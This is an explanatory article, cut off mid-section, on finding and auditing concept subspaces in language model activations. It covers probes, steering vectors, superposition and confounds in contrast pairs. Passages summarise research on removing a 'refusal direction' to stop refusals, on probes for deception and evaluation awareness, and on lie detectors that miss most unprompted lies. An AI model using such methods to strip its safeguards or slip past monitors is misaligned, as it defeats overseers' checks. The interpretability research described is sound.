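# Identifying and auditing semantic subspaces in language model representations

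## What a semantic subspace is

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and transforms that list step by step. Some concepts that describe a text, such as its language or the day of the week it mentions, correspond to identifiable directions or regions in the space of these lists. A semantic subspace is the set of all combinations of a few such directions that together represent one concept. Researchers look for these subspaces to learn what information is present in a model partway through its computation, which its written answer may not show.

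### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called its embedding. Older systems such as GloVe were little more than a table of embeddings. These are called static word embeddings because a word has the same embedding in every context. For example, "bank" gets the same numbers in "river bank" as in "bank loan".

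Modern language models start from such a table and pass the numbers through dozens of layers. At each token position the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. Layers also carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so after a few layers the list at "bank" depends on the words before it. An activation is the contents of the list at one layer and one token position. In Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the final activation with each vocabulary token's unembedding vector, which is another list of numbers. A closer match makes that token more probable as the next one.

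The individual coordinates of a residual stream have no special meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could mix all the coordinates of an embedding with an invertible linear map, undo the mixing in the weights that follow, and get a model with identical outputs. Coordinate 817 in the new model would then be unrelated to coordinate 817 in the original. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions rather than in single coordinates.

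### Directions, projections and subspaces

A vector is a list of numbers that we can picture as an arrow from the origin. Its direction is where the arrow points, regardless of its length. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If both vectors have length 1, their dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

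Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (4, 2), and a concept has the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product of h and u is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. Multiplying u by 4 gives (2.4, 3.2), the projection of h onto the line through u. This is the part of the activation that lies along the concept's direction. The remainder, (1.6, −1.2), is perpendicular to u, so a readout along u gives zero for it. The simplest way to delete the concept from the activation is to keep only this remainder.

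The arithmetic is the same with more than one direction. If u₁, …, u_k have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their linear combinations form a k-dimensional subspace, and the projection of h onto it is (h·u₁)u₁ + … + (h·u_k)u_k. A subspace in the strict sense is flat, passes through the origin, and contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each, including negative multiples. Some of what researchers call a concept's subspace does not meet these conditions.

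### King, queen and the analogy tests

The idea that concepts are directions is older than today's language models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in a set of static word embeddings, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If this holds in general, adding the same gender vector to the embedding of any masculine word gives roughly the embedding of its feminine counterpart.

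How well linear analogies hold in word embeddings depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports GloVe's scores on questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", which are answered by computing b − a + c and choosing the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result. GloVe scored 75% on one such test but below 30% on BATS, a larger collection that Anna Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016. Such results show only that particular embeddings contain linear analogies for particular relations on a particular list of questions, and the same restriction applies to nearly every result about modern models.

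### The shapes a concept can take

The simplest candidate is a single direction, such as one from English to French. Its sign matters because moving from "king" to "queen" is the opposite of moving from "queen" to "king". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, therefore define a concept's representation as a half-line rather than a full line.

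Some concepts need a flat subspace of several dimensions. Representing a place's latitude and longitude, for example, takes two directions, which span a plane. The linear subspace hypothesis is the stronger claim that *all* the information a model holds about a concept lies in one linear subspace. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tests this hypothesis on verbal number (whether a verb is singular or plural) and on sentiment in restaurant reviews. Erasing a linear subspace removed most of the information about verbal number and about some of the sentiment concepts. This result is weaker than the hypothesis, though it may be enough for many practical purposes.

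*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a statistical criterion for deciding whether a plane represents one concept or two. A multi-dimensional representation is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Otherwise, it is irreducible. Latitude and longitude would be roughly independent, while dog breeds would be an example of parts that never occur together.

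Engels and colleagues' main example is the days of the week. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, both older open models, the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle, and so do the months. A circle is a manifold, the general name for a smooth curve or surface, and this one lies in a plane. No single direction in the plane captures the whole concept. Along the axis through Monday, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value. To test whether the circle affects the output, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so having a circular representation does not guarantee that a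 model can use it.

A circle of points also doesn't guarantee that positions between the points mean anything. Engels and colleagues saw "very late on Monday" move towards Tuesday and took this as a sign that the circle tracks continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested that reading, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but pushing it along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. This evidence fits seven separate states arranged in a ring better than a continuous circle. Any smooth curve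 fitted through a few averages raises the same question of whether the positions between them mean anything.

Other concepts lie on different curves. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral that needs at least three dimensions. The shape can also change with the task. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared seven candidate shapes for the same birthdays in three small models. A circle fitted best for questions about who was oldest or came first, and separate clusters fitted best for questions about who was born in a given season. They also report that rival shapes often have similar scores.

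Other proposals treat a concept as a bounded region. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues represent a category such as "animal" as a polytope, a many-dimensional polygon, whose corners correspond to the category's members. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) defines "bird" as the region where the readings along the directions for "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs" all exceed a threshold. Both build these regions from directions, but the regions are not subspaces.

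The last kind of object is a sparse set of directions. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write an activation as a sum of a few concept vectors, each with a positive weight, chosen from a very large collection. "Paris" might combine "France", "capital cities" and "art", and leave out "baseball". The set of all such activations is a union of cones. It is not a subspace, because adding two of its members can give a point outside it. For example, if only one concept can be active at a time and two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), their sum, (1, 1), has two active concepts and is not in the set. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from activations, produce objects of this kind, and so does the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which assigns one direction to each vocabulary word. Referring to "the subspace" of a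 dictionary can be misleading, because once the dictionary contains as many independent directions as the activation has numbers, its combinations fill the whole space and every activation lies in that "subspace".

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on semantic subspaces relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions or flat subspaces of activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularized the idea. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a linear method.

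Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that the phrase covers both a strong claim, that *all* the concepts a network uses are linear directions, and a weak claim, that *some* are.

The strong form is false. The weekday circle is enough to refute it if "direction" means one dimension, though Engels and colleagues note that the circle is still linear in a looser sense, because it sits inside a low-dimensional flat subspace. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) give a deeper counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that processes tokens one after another, to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks stored the token at each position by magnitude instead of direction, in layers like those of an onion. Every direction cuts through several layers, so no linear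 subspace isolates one token.

The onion representation was the only solution in networks with 48 or 64 hidden units. Networks with 128 units or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. This is somewhat reassuring for people who study large language models, but Csordás and colleagues also note that the usual causal experiments intervene only on linear representations. Such experiments would miss an onion representation if a model had one.

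The weak form, by contrast, is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues observe that a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the concept was not one of the "some" the claim covers. Positive results do not establish a general law either, because studies use the same name for different things. "Gender" is the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another, and a result about one does not settle the other. Models also go out of date, and evidence about an old model may not hold for its successor.

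Results from a model trained on records of the board game Othello show how much a probe's accuracy can depend on how the concept is defined. Neel Nanda and colleagues used linear probes, small classifiers that predict a label from activations, to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, and accuracy was only 62–75%. It rose to 99% when the labels became "my piece" and "your piece", although the board and the activations were the same. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can fail a test only once someone has specified the model, the place in the model, the concept and the dataset. This seems logically right to me, and the requirement is easy to meet.

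### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Even for one fixed concept, "linear" has more than one meaning. Park and colleagues separate three:

- Subspace: the differences between paired words ("woman" minus "man", "queen" minus "king") all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept's value from the activation.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes this concept and leaves the others alone.

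A single vector may not serve all three purposes. The following example uses the set-up from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, with invented numbers. Suppose a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), so that a text about a happy cat is represented by their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Taking the dot product of this sum with the "cat" vector gives 1.6 rather than 1, because "happy" contributes 0.6. Taking it with the probe (1, −0.75) gives 1, because the probe is perpendicular to "happy". The best vector for adding "cat" is therefore (1, 0), but (1, −0.75) is better for detecting it.

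Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain the distinction between activation differences and probe weights through a change of units. If one axis of activation space is stretched by a factor of two, the difference between two activations doubles along that axis, while the probe weight on that axis must halve to give the same reading. The activation difference and the probe weights are both lists of 4,096 numbers, so code can compute a cosine between them, but its value depends on the choice of units.

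Park and colleagues prove that the three senses can coincide. Differences between paired unembedding vectors give the measurement direction, and differences between paired context vectors give the intervention direction. The two directions become the same vector under the causal inner product, a redefinition of angles that Park and colleagues estimate from the spread of the unembedding vectors. Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. Lee and colleagues stress that the proof covers only the final layer, where the model compares activations with unembedding vectors, whereas most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

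### Superposition

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. Language models seem to handle far more concepts than that. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a tiny network that had to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring concepts in the pentagon interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that when two neighbours are active, a projection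 onto one of them returns 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. This interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller case, in which a single number stores two rare concepts, one as +1 and the other as −1. A decoder that treats positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second errs only when both are active and cancel out. But the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either concept, however rare they are. A concept can therefore be present and recoverable even when a linear probe for it scores poorly.

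Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a model needs for its concepts to be read out linearly. If at most k out of m concepts are active at once, a non-linear decoder needs a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). For a linear decoder, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and it can't be much smaller. Doubling the number of active concepts therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear readout and quadruples those needed for linear readout. In both cases, the number of concepts a model can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

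### Why random directions are nearly at right angles

This capacity exists because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal, a property that can also mislead. If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that one direction becomes the first axis, the cosine between the two is the first coordinate of the other's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle within one degree of a right angle.

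Choosing a large set of directions carefully does not bring their average squared overlap much below that of random directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of N(N − d)/d on the total squared overlap of N directions in d dimensions. Averaged over all pairs, this bound approaches 1/d as N grows, which is the average for random directions.

Two arbitrary vectors in a model's representation space usually have a cosine near zero, so a cosine of 0.01 between the directions for "truthful" and "polite" is little evidence that the model keeps the two concepts apart. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi raise this objection to Park and colleagues' findings of right angles between concepts and polytopes for categories. They found the same patterns nearly everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them.

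A large cosine also needs a baseline, and a useful one is the typical cosine between random directions drawn from the model's own activations. The figure of 1/√d assumes directions spread evenly over the whole space, but Mackey and colleagues note that real activations occupy a much smaller part of it. If the vectors mostly fill 100 dimensions, the typical cosine between unrelated ones is 0.1, more than six times the typical size in the full 4,096 dimensions.

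## Stating the claim and collecting the examples

Lee and colleagues require a researcher to make four choices before computing anything: the concept and its labels, the model, the place in the model to read from, and the kind of text the claim should cover. Each choice can change the result, and none can be recovered from the final number, so a cosine or a probe's accuracy means little unless the researcher states all four.

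### Concept, model, site and text

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept as a set of possible labels, such as two genders or 28 professions. Writing down the labels forces a choice that the concept's name leaves open, such as whether "gender" means the gender of a person or of a noun.

The Othello network shows how much the choice of labels matters. It saw only lists of moves and learned to predict the next legal one. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the board from its activations while linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence for a non-linear representation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network but changed the labels from colours to "mine"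 and "yours", which raised the accuracy of linear probes from 62–75% to 99%. In the first layer, linear probes for colour barely beat always guessing a square's most common state, while probes for the new labels reached 91%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for the new labels.

This happens because a black piece is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns. If the network represents "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1 along some direction, a black piece's value is +1 half the time and −1 otherwise, so a linear probe can't get the colour from that direction. The probe can still separate empty squares from occupied ones, which probably keeps its score from being lower. On odd turns alone, the two sets of labels would be identical and "black" would look perfectly linear. The result can therefore depend as much on the choice of data as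 on the choice of labels.

Nanda and colleagues also pushed activations along these directions to flip a piece's owner. The network's predicted moves then had 0.10 errors on average when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the push. This is good evidence that "mine" is a variable the network itself uses rather than just a convenient label.

The claim also needs a checkpoint (one saved version of the model's weights) and a site (a layer and a token position). Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B to detect lies it had not been told to tell. The probes were 93% accurate over the tokens of the answer but 53% accurate, close to chance, at the last token of the prompt. Yet the steering vectors that best caused or suppressed lying came from that last prompt token, so the best site for detecting a concept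 may be a poor one for changing it.

Picking the token position by a fixed index is risky. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that a fixed index often landed on padding or the end-of-text token, so they had to find the right token separately for each model.

Lee and colleagues also ask researchers to state how much error the claim allows, and whether they are claiming that the concept can be read from the activations or that the model's later computation uses it.

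### The four parts of a claim

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it names its equivalences, its object, the procedure and the property asserted. They state this in the language of group theory, but it comes down to four questions:

- Which changes to the activations would merely redescribe the same representation?
- Is the claim about a step from one activation to another, a readout, a line or a subspace?
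- How did the researcher compute that object?
- What does the claim say about it, and does this stay true under every redescription?

A steering vector is a step from one activation to another, while a probe is a readout, so a change of units changes their coordinates in opposite ways. For example, the step (1, 1) and the probe (1, 1) have a cosine of 1. If we stretch the first axis by a factor of two, they become (2, 1) and (0.5, 1). The probe's reading of the step is still 2, but the cosine drops to 0.8. Anyone who steers with a probe's weights, or compares them with a steering vector, assumes that the current units are the right ones.

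The dimension of a subspace doesn't depend on this assumption, because two directions that span a plane still span a plane after any invertible linear map. Only rotations and uniform scaling preserve cosines, and only rotations preserve lengths. "This concept occupies a plane" is therefore a safer claim than "these two concepts are at right angles", and a claim about the strength at which steering works depends most on the units. This advantage applies only to exact dimension. With noisy activations, one must instead count the directions with noticeable variance, and that count depends on relative lengths.

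This matters more at some sites in the model than at others. An attention head, the component that moves information between token positions, compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot product. Stretching all the queries along an axis and shrinking all the keys along it by the same factor changes no output, so the cosine between two keys is partly an accident of training. This rescaling does not change the residual stream. Yao and colleagues also consider the objection that an auditor is studying one particular set of weights, and the angles are facts about those weights. They accept this, but want to see the same angles in other training runs before anyone generalises. For an audit of a single model, the objection seems strong enough to justify using cosines.

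Their clearest example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation over 128 harmless instructions from the average over 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, which gave one candidate vector for each combination. They then chose the candidate that best stopped refusals when ablated and best caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour.

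They added the chosen vector at full length to cause refusals, and removed the whole line through it to prevent them. The vector's length and sign don't affect the removal. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but object to the combined conclusion that there is "a single refusal direction", because the first experiment concerns a step and the second a line. It would be more careful to make two separate claims, that adding this step causes refusals and that removing this line prevents them. This is a modest correction that doesn't change the experimental results.

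### Contrast pairs and their confounds

The refusal study labelled its examples by whether the instruction was harmful, but its harmful and harmless instructions came from different collections, so they differ in more than harm. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUC of 0.993, and that length alone gives 0.80. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

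The usual remedy is the contrast pair, two texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels what the texts share. The recipe in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) requires 25 pairs of sentences, where the two sentences in each pair differ only in the word that expresses the concept. Sentence structure and topic should vary from pair to pair, so that the direction does not depend on one kind of sentence.

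When a concept is more than a single word, naming it in the text may produce a direction that represents the word instead of the concept. *U-Space* (2026) describes pairs that create uncertainty through ambiguity, missing information or conflicting evidence, without using words about uncertainty. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists common failures: a clue contains the target word or a close relative ("teaching" for "teacher"), one side of a pair changes the subject, or the two sides differ in style.

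If the effects on an activation add up, we can calculate how much of a confound remains in the difference in means. Suppose the concept shifts activations by c and multiple-choice format shifts them by f. If 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones are multiple-choice, the difference in means is c + 0.8f. Adding more examples in these proportions won't reduce the 0.8f term, but making the share of multiple-choice questions equal in both sets will remove it.

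Probes for whether a model recognises a test usually compare benchmark questions with user chats, which differ in both purpose and format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and then gave it user requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality. When Devbunova trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, the error fell to 7.2%.

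Despite this improvement, the new probe may have learned to distinguish MuTual, a dialogue dataset, from the user chats. The casual "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from MuTual, which give a model little reason to suspect a test, yet the probe classified 100% of them as evaluations. Crossing two factors removes the correlation between them, but not the other differences between the sources.

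The wording that announces a test is also a confound. Noël placed identical tasks inside six framings that announced an evaluation and six that suggested ordinary use, which makes 36 pairs. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, while directions from the same pair with different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the probe's score rose with model size under 21 pairs and fell under 15. Two research groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models by choosing different framings. Adding framings solves this problem in a way that adding tasks does not, and Noël estimates that a reliable ranking of models needs at least nine or ten framings. Studies normally use one.

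Length is easier to control. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of user chats from each. In one comparison in *U-Space*, matching lengths lowered a length-only baseline's score from 67.7 to 52.7, but lowered the proposed method's score only from 74.3 to 71.0.

The examples also have to resemble the text that the claim covers. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) says that probe training data is almost always synthetic and concludes that covering the target text matters more than making the examples hard.

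### Misbehaviour on request and unprompted misbehaviour

The easiest way to get examples of a model lying is to tell it to lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such examples count as deception. A model that plays a liar on request may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so that its false statement is sincere. And a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably has a conditioned reflex rather than a plan. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the circumstances to see which explanation fits. If a model deceives to make a listener believe something, its behaviour should change when the listener clearly won't believe it.

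Whether the model was told to deceive affects the measurements. Luikham compared scenarios that ordered the model to deceive with scenarios that only gave it an incentive. Over the answer tokens, the deception directions from the two kinds of scenario had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions. Probes trained on unprompted lies were 98% accurate on instructed ones, but probes trained on instructed lies were at most 89% accurate on unprompted ones. Probes trained on instructed data to identify the type of lie recognised only 16% of the unprompted fabrications.

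*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Its detectors separated instructed lies from truthful answers with an AUC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUC for unprompted lies was only 0.53 to 0.72. At the threshold chosen for use, they flagged 9% of the unprompted lies in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The two studies used different scenarios and detectors, so it is unclear why their results differ so much. A researcher should record how each example arose and keep instructed and unprompted examples separate. Testing a claim about unprompted behaviour requires a test set of unprompted examples, even if the training set contains both kinds.

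### Three sets of data

Naowarat and colleagues divide the examples into three non-overlapping sets. They use one to find the subspace, one to train a probe on the projections, and one to test that probe. Many earlier studies used the same examples to find the subspace and train the probe, which makes the results look better than they are. LEACE, a concept erasure method, is mathematically guaranteed to leave no linearly readable trace of a concept in the data used to fit it, but Naowarat and colleagues found that some of the concept remained readable when they used separate sets.

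Choosing a layer also requires examples that are not in the test set. If a researcher tries 30 layers and reports the best score on the test set, part of that score is luck. Arditi and colleagues chose their layer using separate validation sets of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions.

A random split often makes the test too easy, because near-copies of one prompt can end up in both the training and test sets. A safer split keeps all versions of a prompt together and reserves whole framings, sources or speakers for the test set. In speech models, Naowarat and colleagues found no method whose subspace captured speaker identity well for speakers not used to fit it.

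### A worked specification: "the model believes it is being tested"

This phrase covers at least two concepts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) separates noticing a test question from suspecting that someone is evaluating the model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Qwen3.5-27B's written reasoning mentioned a test question in 34.5% of cases and an evaluator's intent in none. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the figures were 0.5% and 14%. The cues also vary by model. When Singh and Chaudhary asked models to explain why a prompt looked like a test, format and artificial details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters and about 60% of those given by models near 12 billion.

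The source of a prompt is a poor label for either concept. Even in real user chats, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluator 9.5% of the time. The model's written reasoning is better evidence, but it misses beliefs the model never states, and asking the model directly changes the prompt. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model to add a § sign to its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation. The sign followed test-question cues rather than suspicions about intent, so it is the wrong label for studying intent.

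They also tested directions built from prompts that announce an evaluator or a real user. These predicted the sign no better than chance on most of the data. On one benchmark, however, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a probe could do very well there without representing any belief.

A specification that takes these results into account might look like this:

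| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Concept | The model suspects that someone is evaluating it. Noticing an exam question gets a separate label. |
| Labels | A judge model reads the reasoning in several answers to each prompt, and a person checks a sample. Mixed cases form their own group. |
| Model | One named checkpoint of Qwen3.5-27B, with its standard chat template. |
| Site | The residual stream at the last token before the reasoning starts, at a layer chosen on validation data. |
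| Text | Single requests in English, without tool use. |
| Examples | Tests and ordinary requests, each in exam format and casual format, with similar lengths and at least ten framings per side. |
| Object and procedure | A subspace of up to three dimensions, computed from the differences in means for the separate framings. |
| Equivalences | Rotations and shifts of the activations count as redescription. Stretches do not. |
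| Data split | Separate prompts for finding the subspace, training the probe and testing. The test set has new framings and sources, and no prompt in it announces a test. |
| Property | A probe inside the subspace predicts the label better than the same procedure with shuffled labels, and flags at most 10% of ordinary requests in exam format. |

The 10% limit is a judgement about tolerable error, and researchers should set it before seeing the results. The specification does not cover whether the model acts on the belief. Its weakest point is the labels. A model that suspects a test but never writes that it does would count as unsuspecting, and a probe's correct detection of the suspicion would count as an error.

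## Estimating a subspace from labelled examples

A researcher with labelled activations can compute either the directions that best separate the classes or the directions along which the classes differ. The two are usually different, which explains much of the disagreement between estimators.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the average activation is μ₊ = (2, 1) when the concept is present and μ₋ = (0, 1) when it is absent. Both classes are equally common and have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so an activation with a high first coordinate usually has a high second coordinate too. The concept shifts only the first coordinate, so the second cannot distinguish the classes on its own.

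### Difference in means

The simplest estimator subtracts one average from the other: Δ = μ₊ − μ₋ = (2, 0). To classify an activation, we take its dot product with Δ and check whether the result is above or below the value at the midpoint, (1, 1). Each class average lies one standard deviation from this threshold, so the rule is right 84% of the time.

The calculation takes one pass over the data and has no settings to tune, but its sampling error can be large in high dimensions. With n examples per class, the expected squared length of the error in Δ is 2/n times the total within-class variance. For n = 100, the typical error in our example has length 0.2, small compared with Δ's length of 2. With 4,096 coordinates of variance 1, the error would have length about 9. Real activations vary much less in most directions, but a difference in means from a few dozen examples can still be mostly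 noise.

### Discriminant analysis and logistic regression

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction with the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. The solution is S⁻¹Δ, where S is the within-class covariance matrix. In our example, it is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from Δ, and it classifies 95% of activations correctly.

The improvement comes from the second coordinate, even though it carries no information about the concept by itself. When the second coordinate is 1 above its average, the first is probably about 0.8 above its own average for reasons unrelated to the concept. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first cancels this shared noise and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6, while the gap between the classes stays at 2. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, LDA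 agrees with the difference in means when the classes have equal, spherical covariances, because there is then no shared noise to cancel.

Logistic regression chooses weights that minimise cross-entropy, the penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the ideal log-odds are linear. In our example they are 5.56x − 4.44y − 1.11, and the weight vector (5.56, −4.44) has the same direction as LDA's. On real activations the two directions can differ, since logistic regression does not assume Gaussian classes. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) also uses a probe with hinge loss, which makes it a linear support vector machine. This loss ignores examples already on the correct side by a safe margin.

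When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix S, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries in 4,096 dimensions, has no inverse. Logistic regression can usually separate the training set perfectly in this case, and its weights then grow without limit unless they are penalised. The usual remedies are to add a multiple of the identity matrix to S, or to penalise large weights in logistic regression. Both move the direction towards the difference in means. In our example, adding the identity matrix to S once gives the direction (1, −0.4), which is 22 degrees from Δ and 92% accurate. A heavily regularised probe and a difference in means may therefore agree simply because of the regularisation.

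### Why the better detector can be the worse steering vector

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "filter" and "pattern", which Stefan Haufe and colleagues introduced in neuroimaging. A filter is the best direction for reading a concept from the activations, and a pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. The LDA direction is a filter. The difference in means is a pattern if the concept varies independently of everything else in the examples.

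Adding the pattern (2, 0) to every activation without the concept moves that whole class exactly onto the other one. To raise the LDA reading by the same amount along the LDA direction, we add (1.22, −0.98), which moves the class average to (1.22, 0.02) instead of (2, 1). The probe's average reading now matches that of the positive class, but the first coordinate has moved too little, and the second, which is unrelated to the concept, has dropped by almost a full standard deviation.

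Steering along the probe's direction may not have the intended effect on the model's output. Suppose a later layer depends on the activation through its dot product with some vector r. Adding Δ changes this dot product by r·Δ, which is its average difference between the classes, for any r. Adding the probe's direction may change it by a different amount. If r = (0.8, 1), the dot product differs by 1.6 between the classes on average, but steering along the probe's direction, (1, −0.8), leaves it unchanged.

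A researcher who has only a probe can recover the pattern by multiplying the probe's weights by Σ, the covariance of activations pooled across both classes. Here Σ has rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and multiplying it by the weights (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), which points along Δ. This method is exact only for least-squares and LDA probes, so for logistic regression it is an approximation.

Fel and colleagues show that both directions maximise predictivity × variance^γ, for different values of γ. Predictivity is the squared correlation with the label, and variance is how much the activations vary along the direction. Setting γ = 0 gives the LDA direction and γ = 1 gives the difference in means. As γ grows, the result approaches the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. In our example, that component lies 29 degrees from Δ, on the opposite side from LDA, and classifies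 only 75% of examples correctly.

They tested this scale on an image classifier trained to tell land birds from water birds, using training images in which the background always matched the bird. They penalised the classifier for relying on the estimated background direction, then measured its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Accuracy was only about 61–63% with the LDA direction. It rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell. This supports using the difference in means to reduce a model's reliance on a concept, but the evidence comes from one image task, and nearby directions did equally well.

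The difference in means can still fail as a steering vector. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, Google's small open model, questions about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference in means separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. It was nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.06) to a refusal direction built from the unembedding vectors of words such as "cannot". The linear argument above doesn't cover this case well, because a language model's later layers are not linear. The labels also recorded whether the entity existed, while the desired behaviour was refusal. A researcher who wants to change refusals should probably start with examples labelled by refusal.

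### Erasing a concept by repeated projection

Concept erasure changes the activations so that no linear probe can recover the concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats two steps:

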